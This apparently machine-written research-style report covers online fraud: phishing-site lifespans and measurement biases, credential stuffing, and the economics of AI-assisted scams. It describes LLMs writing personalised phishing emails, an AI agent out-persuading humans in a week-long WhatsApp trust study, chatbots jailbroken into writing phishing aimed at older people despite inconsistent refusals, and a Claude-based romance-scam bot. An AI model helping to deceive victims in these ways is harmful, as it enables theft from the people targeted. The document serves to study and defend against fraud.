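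Login protections are the other common explanation. A code sent to a phone can stop a thief who has only the password, but it can't stop the account's owner from deciding to pay a fake shop. PYMNTS's *Scams Gain 10 Percentage Points in Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026) is consistent with persuading people to pay having become more important, although scams' share can also rise because other kinds of fraud have shrunk.

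The idea that better protection pushed criminals out of phishing is conjecture. DoppelCart's checkouts capture one-time codes, so some criminals have already learned to get around them. The 61% rise in phishing detections also counts against the idea. Records showing the same groups moving from stolen passwords to fake sales would be stronger evidence for it. BogusBazaar's operators could do both in the same checkout, by stealing a customer's card details and charging for the shoes.

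## Phishing sites that last half as long, and the use of stolen logins

In Akamai's data, phishing detections grew more slowly than scam detections, and phishing sites lasted much less time than before. Criminals don't need a site to last long now that replacing it has become very cheap.

### Kits and rented services

With a phishing kit, a criminal can steal passwords without knowing how to build a website. The kit supplies copies of a brand's pages and the code that records what visitors type. The buyer installs it on a web server, sends messages with a link, and later downloads whatever the victims entered. *Sunrise to Sunset* (2020), by Oest, Zhang and colleagues, describes these steps as the three phases of a large phishing attack. Some kits can also intercept the codes that victims receive by text message, while they are still on the page.

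With a rented service, the customer may not even handle the files. The operator maintains the pages and hosting, while the customer chooses a brand and finds victims, much as BogusBazaar's franchisees ran shops on the core team's servers. Akamai (2025) calls this kind of business "fraud as a service" and says it has made phishing and identity fraud easier even for novices.

A phisher can replace a lost site with little money or effort. The kit, the list of targets and the place where stolen passwords arrive can all survive a takedown, so the phisher needs only a new address and somewhere to put another copy of the files. Sometimes both are free. *Nearly 40,000 phishing attacks hit US financial firms in H1 2026* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that one in eight phishing addresses aimed at those firms in that period used free hosting. Securelist's *Phishers are hijacking legitimate cloud infrastructure*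 lists GitHub Pages, Netlify and Vercel among the legitimate platforms where phishing pages appear. These platforms give users an address under the platform's own domain, so phishers don't have to register one. Pogorelec writes that criminals also put phishing pages on ordinary websites they have broken into, and so benefit from those sites' good reputations.

Other criminals pay to keep their sites online. Some use "bulletproof" hosts, which ignore complaints. Within six months, one such host, Omegatech in the Seychelles, was hosting 3% of the phishing aimed at the American financial sector, Udinmwen reports. Others use fast flux, which keeps changing the IP address behind a domain so that blocking any one computer achieves little. *Silent Push Tracks a Mass Phishing Operation Through Fast Flux* (Kelly, 2026) describes how the security firm Silent Push became a customer of a fast-flux service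 to see how it worked, and found a global phishing operation that it considered nearly impossible to detect. A few well-protected sites can raise the average lifespan considerably, even if most phishing pages disappear within a day.

### What the lifespan figure measures

The average duration fell from 48.3 days in the last quarter of 2025 to 22 days in the second quarter of 2026, but news reports disagree about what was measured. Muncaster writes about phishing attacks and Lagonsin about phishing campaigns, and neither defines the term. The difference can be large. If a criminal runs ten sites one after another for six days each, the average site lasts six days but the campaign lasts 60.

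The halved lifespan probably refers to individual sites rather than whole campaigns. Lagonsin says that attackers were rotating their infrastructure more quickly, with some replacement sites appearing within hours of a takedown. This would explain shorter-lived sites better than shorter campaigns, because quick replacement keeps a campaign going.

"Site" could mean a domain or a single page. Nearly a third of 29,300 phishing indicators involved hosting platforms, according to CircleID's *Phishing Has Moved Below the Registrable Domain, but Abuse Policy Has Not*. A phishing page on such a platform might last a few hours, while the platform's domain stays online for years.

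Academic researchers have measured much shorter lifespans for phishing sites, perhaps partly because they use different start and end points. Oest and colleagues worked with a large financial company that phishers often imitated. Many fake pages loaded logos and other files from the company's real servers, so the company could see when people visited those pages. Over the year to September 2019, the average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last.

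In *7 Days Later* (2025), Lee, Lim and colleagues followed 286,237 phishing addresses that security companies, banks and others had reported to a shared list. Their software visited each address every 30 minutes and treated it as offline after three failed visits in a row. The addresses lasted an average of 54 hours after detection, but half were offline within five and a half hours.

Another study, *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), found that domains criminals had registered for phishing took a median of 16.3 days to reach a blocklist.

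| Measurement | Clock starts | Clock stops | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akamai, second quarter of 2026 | not stated | not stated | 22 days | – |
| Oest and colleagues | first victim's visit | last victim's visit | 21 hours | – |
| Lee and colleagues | detection | site goes offline | 54 hours | 5.5 hours |
| *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* | registration | detection | 206 days | 16.3 days |

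Akamai's figures are surprisingly high compared with those from the two studies of live sites. The longest-lasting address Lee and colleagues found stayed up for 38.4 days, less than Akamai's average for late 2025. Their maximum may be too low, because the longest times for most of the leading brands cluster around 30 or 31 days, which suggests that the software may have stopped tracking sites after about a month. But even with a much higher maximum, there would still be a wide gap between the averages.

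Domains that sit unused before an attack may explain part of the gap. If Akamai measures lifespan from when Bolster first notices a registered but empty domain, the figure includes weeks of waiting. The average could then have halved because criminals launched attacks sooner after registering domains, even if victims could reach the pages for just as long.

The average is also a poor guide to how long a typical site lasts. If 80 out of 100 phishing sites last five days and the other 20 last about 221 days, the average is roughly 48 days. If the long-lived sites start lasting only 90 days, the average falls to 22 days, although the other 80 have not changed. A median would show whether something like this happened.

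The first day matters most for potential victims. Oest and colleagues found that defenders detected an attack an average of nine hours after the first victim arrived, and that browser warnings took another seven hours to reach full effect. By then, most of the attack's 21 hours had passed. A site that disappears after 22 days instead of 48 has usually already caught most of its victims. The biggest attacks are an exception. The largest tenth accounted for 89% of victims, and some campaigns stayed online for up to nine months. If those were the sites that disappeared sooner in 2026, the change would have protected many more people.

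### Faster criminals or faster defenders?

Lagonsin reports that Akamai attributes the shorter lifespans to criminals replacing their sites more quickly. Fewer victims reach a site once filters and browsers recognise its address, and a kit makes it easy to set up a new one. Lee and colleagues describe an Instagram phishing campaign that sent victims to an address that changed nine times in 24 hours.

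Criminals already had kits, free hosting and bulk domain registration in late 2025, so their ability to replace a site within hours doesn't show that they have started rotating sites faster. Akamai would need evidence that more sites were closing before anyone had tried to remove them.

Faster takedowns would also shorten phishing sites' lifespans. Akamai says AI has cut some investigations from days to less than an hour, and it launched its Brand Guardian product between the two quarters. Bolster AI, which sells takedowns, says automated ones can deal with fraudulent websites in hours rather than days or weeks. Bolster would benefit from taking credit for the shorter lifespans, yet neither Muncaster nor Lagonsin mentions faster takedowns as a cause.

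Older research suggests that a quick response can shorten the life of a phishing site. *Evaluating the effectiveness of Phishing Reports on Twitter* (2021) tracked phishing addresses that people had reported publicly. Among those that went offline, the median time to do so was 403 minutes when an organisation replied to the report and 1,172 minutes when none did. The replies may not have caused the difference, since organisations could have been quicker to answer reports about sites that were easy to remove. After a week, 31% of all the reported addresses were still active.

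How a phishing site goes offline doesn't always show who took it down. Lee and colleagues found that in 67% of disappearances, the domain's IP address could no longer be looked up. This can happen when a registrar suspends the domain or when a criminal abandons the site. Bolster could compare the lifespans of sites it asked hosts to remove with those of sites it left alone. If only the first group's lifespans had shortened, takedowns would be the more likely cause.

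The two explanations can also reinforce each other. A criminal who loses sites more quickly has to replace them more quickly.

Some phishing sites appear to be offline while they are still running. Arghire (2026) reports in *Bank Phishing Sites Show Fake 'Suspended' Pages to Evade Takedowns* that more than 200 bank phishing sites showed the fraudulent page to first-time visitors and a fake "suspended" notice to anyone who returned. A monitor that rechecked such a site could record its last activity weeks too early. These sites are too few to change an average based on millions, but ordinary cloaking causes the same error whenever a page recognises the monitor on a later visit. Sites can also stop working and then return. Of the addresses that Lee and colleagues followed, 3.2% started working again after three failures in a row.

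### Less time to watch

Recent sites may also seem short-lived because nobody has tracked them for long. If Bolster stopped its count on 30 June 2026, a site that opened in November 2025 could have 200 days of recorded activity, but one that opened on 20 June 2026 could have at most ten, even if it stayed online for months afterwards.

This bias can be large. If Bolster stopped measuring on 30 June and sites appeared at a steady rate through the second quarter, the average measured lifespan could not have exceeded about 45 days, even if none of the sites had closed. That is below the 48.3-day average for the last quarter of 2025.

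More realistic assumptions give an even lower figure. The table shows the average lifespan that Bolster would have recorded for sites that opened in the second quarter if true lifespans had not changed since late 2025. One column assumes that every site is equally likely to close on any given day. The other uses the earlier example, in which a fifth of sites last about 221 days and the rest last five.

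| Last day of observation | Equal chance of closing each day | A fifth of sites last 221 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2026 | 27 days | 13 days |
| 31 August 2026 | 42 days | 26 days |

Akamai reported 22 days. In three of the four cases, the cut-off date alone would produce at least most of the reported fall. In the fourth, which combines a late cut-off with an equal chance of closing, most of the fall would be due to what criminals and defenders did.

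A surge of sites late in the quarter would make the bias worse, and there may have been one. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body that collects phishing reports, recorded 425,808 attacks in June 2026, its highest monthly total since April 2023 (APWG, 2026).

The coverage of Akamai's report doesn't give the date when observation stopped. The report came out in late October and includes login data from August, so Bolster may well have followed the sites past June. Akamai may also have grouped sites by the quarter in which they closed, which would avoid this problem. But when phishing is growing, that method makes sites look shorter-lived than they are, because the long-lived sites from the latest surge are still open and aren't counted yet.

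A fairer comparison would follow every site for the same number of days. If, for example, 40% of the sites from late 2025 were still active after 30 days but only 20% of those from spring 2026 were, that would show that lifespans had shortened. Until Akamai publishes such a comparison, shorter observation time explains the reported drop at least as well as criminals or defenders acting faster.

### How many phishing sites are live at once

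At face value, the shorter lifespans outweigh the 61% rise in phishing detections, so fewer sites are live at any one time. If 100 new sites appeared each day and each lasted 48.3 days, 4,830 would be live at once. If 161 appeared each day and each lasted 22 days, 3,542 would be live, or 27% fewer.

However, the rise in detections apparently begins in the third quarter of 2025, and the fall in lifespan begins in the fourth. The number of phishing sites Bolster detected in that fourth quarter is missing. APWG's own count of phishing attacks fell by 4% between the two quarters, from 892,494 to 853,244. If Bolster's count had grown steadily, it would have risen by about 17% instead.

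| Phishing detections in the fourth quarter of 2025 | Rise from then to the second quarter of 2026 | Fall in live sites |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the third quarter | 61% | 27% |
| 4% lower, as in APWG's count | 68% | 23% |
| 17% higher, from steady growth | 37% | 37% |

The choice of starting quarter therefore changes the size of the fall in live sites but not its direction. The lifespan figure is a bigger problem. With 61% more detections, the number of live sites stays the same if the true average lifespan in the second quarter was 30 days, and rises if it was longer. For the number to have risen, the cut-off need only have lowered the measured average by just over eight days.

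The measured lifespan may also include long periods when the pages weren't working, such as the weeks before a criminal puts a dormant domain to use. In that case, the 27% doesn't measure how many pages could steal a password.

### What happens to a stolen password

In a study by Oest and colleagues, at least 7.42% of visitors to the phishing pages gave up their login details and later had a fraudulent transaction on their account. The thief knows which service a phished password belongs to, and the victim has often supplied other identifying details with it.

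Passwords leaked in a data breach are older than phished ones and less certain to work. A thief may have a million email and password pairs from a games forum and want to use them at a clothing retailer. In credential stuffing, a program tries each pair on the retailer's login page and gets into the accounts of customers who used the same password on both sites.

Trying all million pairs is slow and conspicuous, so some attackers first check which email addresses have an account. Many websites reveal this by responding differently to known and unknown addresses. If only 50,000 of the million addresses belong to the retailer's customers, the attacker can skip 95% of the login attempts. The retailer then sees fewer failed logins, which makes the attack harder to notice.

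A criminal with a working password can take over the account. Pogorelec writes that attackers look for saved payment methods, reward points and personal details. They may also change the contact details and recovery settings, so that password reset emails go to them instead of the owner. They can order goods with a saved card even if the site hides its number. Reward points can be even easier to steal, since many people check them less often than their bank balance.

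The account owner may find out from a notice about an unfamiliar purchase, from missing points, or from a password that no longer works. The company then has to handle disputed payments and refund requests, and restore the account to its owner.

Attempts to compromise accounts after login more than quadrupled in a year, according to HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026). HUMAN, which sells protection against such attacks, counted attempts, so successful takeovers may have grown at a different rate.

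Bolster's count of phishing pages includes none of this. One page can supply passwords for thousands of takeovers, and a breach can supply millions of passwords without any phishing. Online scams expose logins too. For example, a fake shop that asks customers to create an account may collect passwords that they also use elsewhere.

### What Akamai's login sample shows

Akamai looked at this later stage in a 30-day sample from July and August 2026 and rated 26.6% of login attempts as high or critical risk. Pogorelec reports that requests to verify an account made up 40% of that risky traffic. If both percentages describe the same set of attempts, risky account checks made up about 11% of all login attempts.

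Lagonsin takes the 26.6% as a sign that attackers may be confirming which accounts are real before they start credential stuffing. The 40% is better evidence for this, because the overall share doesn't show what the risky attempts were for. Even the 40% isn't conclusive, because many honest customers also enter an email address to find out whether they have an account, and a login page that asks for the address first may check it at every sign-in.

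A risk score is a prediction based on clues, such as an unfamiliar device, an unusual location or an implausible typing speed. A customer who signs in from a hotel on a new phone may match several. The coverage doesn't include figures for how many of the flagged attempts were attacks, how many Akamai's customers blocked, or how many ended in a takeover.

The percentage is also a share of login attempts, not visitors, so a few programs that make many attempts can raise it a lot. If 734 customers each log in once and one program makes 266 attempts, the risky share is 26.6%, even though only one of the 735 visitors was malicious. That program may not have got into any account.

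A single month doesn't show a trend, because credential stuffing comes in waves and one large attack on one retailer could raise the share for the whole sample. A figure for the summer of 2025, ideally from the same companies, would help show whether the share has changed. The share for websites in general could also be lower, since companies that pay to have their logins scored may have more trouble with automated attacks than others.

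### Fake accounts and card testing

Criminals who don't have anyone's password can open new accounts, and Pogorelec writes that they do this to collect welcome bonuses and exploit promotions. If a shop gives each new customer a $10 voucher, 1,000 fake customers can collect $10,000. Each account looks like an ordinary registration, so someone can detect the fraud only by noticing that many accounts share a device, a delivery address or a pattern in their names.

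Criminals may register under a synthetic identity to pass stricter checks. LexisNexis Risk Solutions analysed more than 116 billion online transactions from 2025 and found an eight-fold increase in synthetic identity fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *Agentic bots and synthetic identities fuel surge in fraud*. Fraud attacks overall grew by 8%, so synthetic identities were probably still a small part of the total, or other kinds of fraud fell.

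Fake accounts are also useful for card testing. A criminal with a list of stolen card numbers doesn't know which cards the banks have cancelled, so they make a small purchase with each one. They can then use the cards that work for larger purchases or resell them for more. A new account lets the criminal run these tests without touching a real customer's account.

The card numbers may well come from a fake shop like those in Akamai's report. The shop's owner can sell them to someone who has never run a scam page, and the cardholder may first learn of the theft from a charge of a dollar or two by a company they have never used.

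## How AI changes the cost of a scam

Muncaster reports that Akamai says AI is drastically lowering criminals' costs. That is plausible for tasks such as writing a personal email, which an LLM can do for a few cents, but not for needs such as a bank account to receive stolen money, which an LLM can't supply.

### What a scammer pays for

Someone running a scam has to find targets, write to them, build web pages, keep up conversations and move the money.

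| Task | What AI can cut | What still costs money |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Researching people online | Adverts, accounts for contacting people |
| Writing and translating | Almost all the labour | Getting messages delivered |
| Building pages | Little, as kits were already cheap | Domains and hosting |
| Holding conversations | Potentially most of the labour | Staff who handle the final payment |
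| Moving the money | Little | Payment accounts, money mules |

The savings are clearest in spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to one recipient. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, timed themselves preparing such emails for four people. On average, they needed 23 minutes to research each person online and another ten to write the email. An AI tool they had built did both for about four cents. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran freely available models on a single graphics processor. They estimated that this took less than three cents and 45 seconds per person. An LLM can also translate the message for almost nothing, so a group no longer needs a fluent speaker for every country it targets.

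AI saves scammers much less on web pages. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a trafficking victim from a Cambodian scam compound who had heard that a copy of an investment platform, with versions for laptops, tablets and phones, cost a little over $200. Even if AI cut that price to zero, a group that takes thousands of dollars from each scam victim would save little.

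Conversation is the largest labour cost in long scams. Gressel and colleagues studied romance-baiting, in which criminals befriend or court someone for weeks before steering them into a fake investment. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with targets or built up their trust. These roughly 260 people did scripted, text-based work that an LLM could plausibly do. The other 13% managed the operation, extracted and laundered the money, and ran the technology.

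Many of the people who carry out romance scams are trafficking victims, held in compounds by debt and the threat of violence. Insiders told the researchers that this labour still cost less than paying an AI company for automated access to its models. Writing an email takes a single request to a model, but a chatbot has to reprocess the earlier conversation with every reply, so a courtship of several weeks costs far more than a few cents. AI could become the cheaper option as model prices fall or if police raids make compounds harder to run.

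AI helps least with moving the money. Herley (2012) points out in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that criminals can steal passwords by the million but must recruit and manage mules to empty the accounts. A money mule receives stolen money in their own account and passes it on. An LLM can write the messages that recruit mules, but each mule still needs a real account, which a bank can freeze. Fake shops face a similar limit because payment companies can cut them off.

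Adverts also cost money whether a person or an LLM writes them. AI might make them more persuasive and so reduce the cost of gaining each customer, but none of these studies measured that.

### Why scammers put people off

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, wanted to explain why so many scam emails told absurd stories about Nigerian fortunes. In one online collection, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money, even though people had come to associate the country with fraud and the scammers could easily have named another.

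Herley argues that the scammer wants most people to ignore the email. Sending it costs almost nothing, but every reply leads to a long correspondence. Someone who writes back for two weeks and then consults a sensible relative has wasted the scammer's time. A ridiculous opening puts off such people, leaving those most likely to pay.

The underlying model is simple. Herley calls someone who would eventually pay a viable target. Pursuing a person makes sense if

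chance of success × gain > chance of failure × cost of a failed attempt.

If G is the net gain from a victim and C is the cost of a failed attempt, the scammer breaks even when the share of viable targets is C / (G + C).

Suppose each victim brings in $2,000 and each failed attempt costs $20 in labor. The scammer breaks even if about 1% of targets pay (20 / 2,020). If an LLM cuts the cost of a failed attempt to $0.20, the break-even share falls to about 0.01%, or one target in 10,000.

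Scammers can do better than pursuing everyone if they can guess who is likely to pay. The scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed had to find out a target's job, age, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations. The workers' team then dropped targets who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts.

One of Herley's examples assumes a fairly good filter, which ranks a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. The table applies that filter to an invented population of one million people, of whom 1,000 would pay $2,000 each.

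| | Failed attempt costs $20 | Failed attempt costs $0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| People worth pursuing | 15,000 | 643,000 |
| Victims | 360 | 985 |
| Profit | $420,000 | $1.84 million |
| Result of pursuing all one million | $18 million loss | $1.80 million profit |

When conversation is expensive, a scammer needs a filter, such as the Nigerian prince story, to put off people who are unlikely to pay. Without it, the scammer would make a ruinous loss instead of a profit. The scammer leaves almost two-thirds of the viable targets alone, because finding them would mean talking to too many people who won't pay. When conversation is cheap, nearly every viable target becomes a victim, and filtering raises profit by only about 2%, so the scammer has little reason to use such a story.

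In this example, the number of victims nearly triples, but the number of people the scammer pursues rises more than fortyfold. Most of the extra people lose only time. If AI affects real scams this way, contact with scammers could grow much faster than losses.

Cheap attempts also make it easier to start scamming. Herley imagines a criminal with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 tries on average. The criminal has a 60% chance of running out of money before the first victim pays. At $0.20 an attempt, the same budget covers 50,000 tries, and the criminal would almost certainly find dozens of victims.

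Lower costs also make scams aimed at small groups more attractive. In Herley's model, a hundredfold fall in the cost of a failed attempt roughly offsets a hundredfold fall in the share of viable targets. A scam that would fool only collectors of a particular watch may not be profitable if each attempt takes $20 of effort, but it could be at $0.20.

### What would keep the range of targets narrow

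The hundredfold saving applies only if conversation is the only cost of a failed attempt. Suppose the scammer also spends $5 on adverts to start each conversation. AI then reduces the cost of a failure from $25 to $5.20, and the break-even share falls from about 1.2% to 0.26%, less than a fivefold improvement. Social media accounts also add to the cost. Profiles with identity documents cost the compounds $70 to $100, so a platform that closes accounts quickly can make each conversation expensive even with AI.

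Scammers would still need to do some filtering if human staff handled the end of the scam. Gressel and colleagues found that romance-baiting groups hand promising victims to senior specialists, who persuade them to invest and deal with any resistance. The groups didn't want to risk weeks of preparation by automating that short final stage. If an LLM sent them every lonely person who answered a message, the specialists would waste time on people who would never invest. The LLM would have to filter these people out, but it could do so after a week of cheap conversation instead of in the first email.

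The need to move the money can also put a fixed limit on the number of victims. If a group's mules can handle only 50 payments a month, a chatbot that finds 500 willing victims won't increase its income tenfold. The group might choose the 50 richest, which would raise the average loss instead of the number of victims.

Other scammers can buy the same tools. As more of them pursue the same people, some targets will already have lost their savings and others will have learned to be suspicious. Heiding and colleagues warn that the large profits they calculate for AI phishing may last only until people and companies adapt.

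Herley also suggested flooding scammers with plausible targets who would never pay. In the model, making viable targets ten times rarer can cut the number of victims by a factor of 1,000 or more. The tactic works because false targets waste expensive labour, so it would do much less harm to a scammer whose chatbot can talk to them for pennies.

### Testing AI-written emails

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people connected with universities and offered each $5. They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails, then sent each person one of four kinds of phishing email at random. Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its regular security training. The table shows the share of people who clicked the link.

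| Email | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by an LLM | – | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI, with human checks | 56% | – |
| Targeted, written by an expert | 54% | 24.2% |

The 2024 result attracted attention because the AI did as well as human experts. But each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates could have differed considerably. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, offering research work to students of any subject, so the experiment compared personalized AI emails with a well-written generic one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), a later version of the paper, uses the same 101 participants, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

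Czybik and colleagues made the fairer comparison. A senior researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 emails, using the same public information and the same invented senders as the AI. Of the 99 people who received one, 24 clicked, a much higher rate than for the AI's emails. The AI was still much cheaper. Its emails cost three cents each, or about $0.30 per click. The handwritten emails would have cost about $2.60 per click, even at the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour that Heiding and colleagues use.

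Czybik and colleagues probably overstate the effect of AI personalisation when they say it almost tripled the click rate compared with generic phishing. The AI wrote personal emails only to staff it could find information about online, while most of the generic emails went to staff without any. Smaller control groups with public information also received generic emails, and their click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, averaging just under 6%. Personalisation raised the click rate about 70% above that average, which is still a large improvement for three cents.

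Emails based on longer profiles were less effective. Only 6.3% of the third of recipients with the longest profiles clicked, compared with more than 12% of the others. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles instead of focusing on the details that would have made a message convincing. People with long profiles may also have been more careful, though they responded to generic emails only slightly less often.

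Before the test, the university warned all staff that phishing exercises were coming, which probably reduced clicks. But it also set its spam filter to let the emails through, which a criminal couldn't do. Still, when the researchers ran 3,949 of the emails through the university's commercial filters, they flagged only one.

In 2025, Fred Heiding and the news agency Reuters tested chatbot-written phishing emails on older people. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes sending 268 of these emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked on a link. Reporters had generated several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work, according to the Reuters article, republished by Carrier Management (2025).

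This experiment shows that chatbot-written emails can fool some older people, but not that they do so better than human-written emails, because no one received any of those. In tests by clients of the security company Proofpoint, 5.8% of simulated phishing emails fooled employees, according to Reuters. The comparable rate for the volunteers was 4.5% of emails. The 11% figure is higher because it is a share of people, most of whom received two or three emails each.

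### A week of conversation

There is less evidence on conversation. Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers to chat with two new acquaintances on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought both were people, but one was an AI agent. It paused before replying, made small typing errors, kept summaries of earlier chats and stayed offline at night. The human partners had six hours of training in scammers' methods.

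On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% and the human partners 18%. Volunteers also reported significantly more trust in the AI. Of the 32 people who started the main study, 22 remained in the analysis, so the gap in installations is about six people. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other.

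The human partners were university staff doing the task as part of their jobs. The researchers acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and, in the compounds, a desperate need to meet quotas. The result therefore doesn't show that an LLM would outperform them.

The volunteers' behaviour suggests why an LLM might be good at this work. They sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI, and several praised how attentively it listened. Software can give every target that much attention, which a compound worker handling dozens of conversations can't. If attention builds trust, AI could make scammers' existing conversations more effective as well as making new ones cheaper. In Herley's model, this would raise the chance of success and lower the cost of failure.

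Some volunteers suspected they were talking to a machine, but they accepted simple excuses. When the agent forgot a name or introduced itself twice, it could blame a bad memory. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly guessed which one.

### From a click to a payment

None of these experiments took anyone's money, and a criminal gains nothing from a click alone. One volunteer who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently given his card details to a real scammer. His bank blocked the $200 charge, which made him a failed attempt in Herley's terms.

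To estimate the profits from AI phishing, Heiding and colleagues had to guess how much money a click would bring in. They assumed that each victim would lose $136 and that 2.35% of clicks would lead to payment, which is the median rate in ordinary marketing. Each AI-written email costs five cents and, on those assumptions, brings in about $1.72. Allowing one minute of human time per email and subtracting the Russian wage, they calculated a profit of about $95 an hour.

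They note that this profit estimate leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money. If someone had to spend ten minutes following up each click, the profit would fall to about $10 an hour. Once the emails are nearly free, most of the remaining cost is in following up the clicks.

Some evidence suggests that the assumed payment rate isn't too high, at least for stolen logins. Oest and colleagues found that at least 7.42% of visitors to ordinary phishing sites later had a fraudulent transaction, which is close to the highest rate that Heiding and colleagues considered, 7.9%. However, people who click on a personalised email might be more or less likely to enter a password.

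Small samples seriously weaken the 2024 email test and the WhatsApp study. Czybik and colleagues largely fix this problem for emails, with 330 clicks on the AI's personalised messages alone. No comparable test exists for long conversations, so the finding that an LLM can gain more trust than a person depends on those 22 volunteers.

Volunteers also differ from victims. People who know they are in a study may be more careful, as Heiding and Lermen suggest about their older participants. But the WhatsApp volunteers had agreed to keep talking, whereas many real targets never answer the first message. Researchers can't easily solve this. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used ratings of how suspicious emails looked, because sending the emails to their intended targets would raise substantial ethical concerns.

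Exact click rates matter less when attempts are so cheap. If 1% of real targets clicked on the emails that Czybik and colleagues generated, instead of 10%, each click would still cost only about $3. The studies are therefore better evidence that AI makes tailored deception affordable than of how many people will fall for it.

Companies train their models to refuse to help with fraud, which could in principle keep the cost of a scam up. In the Reuters tests, refusals were inconsistent, and a chatbot that turned down a request in one session sometimes accepted it in the next. A more basic problem, according to Heiding and colleagues, is that a good phishing email can contain the same words as an honest one. Romance-baiting is even harder to recognise, since scammers may use the LLM only for friendly conversation and have a person handle the investment. Newer models may refuse more reliably,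 and companies can close the accounts of customers they catch.

Criminals can avoid both obstacles by running a model on their own computers. Czybik and colleagues did this with small open models, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. These models were far weaker than the best models of 2026. In a small trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets, so criminals who run a small model privately may lose some quality. They could easily accept that loss when each email costs three cents.

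## What is known about criminals' use of AI agents

An LLM can write a phishing email for about three cents, but someone still has to send it, run the page behind the link and turn the stolen passwords into money. An AI agent could take over some of that work. In October 2026 several experts said that agents were already making cybercrime cheaper, but they were describing break-ins at companies, and there is much less evidence that agents run scams.

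### What experts said in October 2026

Snorre Fagerland, principal threat researcher at the security company NorForge, searched the web for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source system that sets several AI agents to work on one problem. From about 2 October he found some two dozen copies that criminals were using, and he could watch the agents work. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes the most prolific user, a Chinese-speaking hacker who gave the agents fewer than 100 characters of instructions. The agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites, mainly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, and got into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere.

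Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 worth of AI, or $50 per successful break-in. With a success rate of roughly 8%, that is about $4 per attempt. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. That much of a person's time would cost $126 even at $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues used in their phishing estimates. The comparison is rough because a skilled hacker would charge far more per hour but might need fewer hours.

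It's less clear what the hacker got for the money. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said its hacked site held only product support information. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took. NorForge has a commercial interest in alarming findings, but it isn't the only source of evidence for the break-ins. Reuters identified the victims through its own review of the hacker's activity.

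*Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports broader conclusions from two university researchers. Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that autonomous attacks were becoming more common, mainly because the tools had improved over the past year or so. Models now write and analyse code much better and can operate other software instead of only producing text. Varun Chandrasekaran, an assistant professor of computer engineering at the University of Illinois, said that agents can run day and night at a "fraction of the cost of human attackers". He cited the $50 break-ins, so his statement is an interpretation of Fagerland's estimate, not a second measurement.

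Companies that sell protection made similar claims about fraud. Akamai said that AI was drastically lowering criminals' costs. ADEX, which detects advertising fraud, said in a press release, *ADEX* (Sultan, 2026), that AI was making familiar scams cheaper and harder to detect.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that open models, which anyone can download, could lead to widespread and devastating cyberattacks. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so restrictions on open ones would help its business. Ji agrees that open models give attackers a cheaper option, although they can be harder to set up. Other experts think open models help defenders more. Forlini cites Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which in July used an open model to fight off an attack by an AI agent after a closed model had refused to help.

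The more cautious writers accept that criminals use AI but describe a less dramatic change. Sandle (2026) writes in *AI-as-a-service* that criminals mostly trade prompts, deepfake tools and access to existing models, which they use to run familiar kinds of fraud on a larger scale. Gressel and colleagues also found that insiders at scam compounds considered trafficked labour cheaper than AI.

AI agents that make hacking easier won't necessarily make scamming easier. An agent attacking a website can try hundreds of approaches and immediately see whether each one worked. But a scammer's target can grow suspicious after one clumsy message, and the scammer still needs an account to receive the payment.

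Hacking does contribute to fraud, however. One of the other hackers Fagerland watched stole a large set of credit card data. Phishers can also put their pages on hacked sites, which cost $50 each, compared with $10 for a new domain, but are less likely to be blocked by security filters. If agents keep making break-ins cheaper, phishers could rely more on hacked sites and less on look-alike domains.

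### From writing aid to agent

Criminals can use AI to draft text or code for a person to use, or to automate one repeated job in a larger system, such as sorting stolen data. An AI agent runs several stages of a crime and chooses each step based on the results of the last one.

Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic, which can see how people use its LLM, Claude. An August report by Anthropic (2025) included the case of a romance scam bot on the messaging app Telegram. According to *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, the bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and advertised Claude as a "high EQ model", meaning one with high emotional intelligence. It helped people write warm, persuasive messages to victims in the United States, Japan and Korea. One user uploaded a picture of a man in a tie and asked how best to compliment him.

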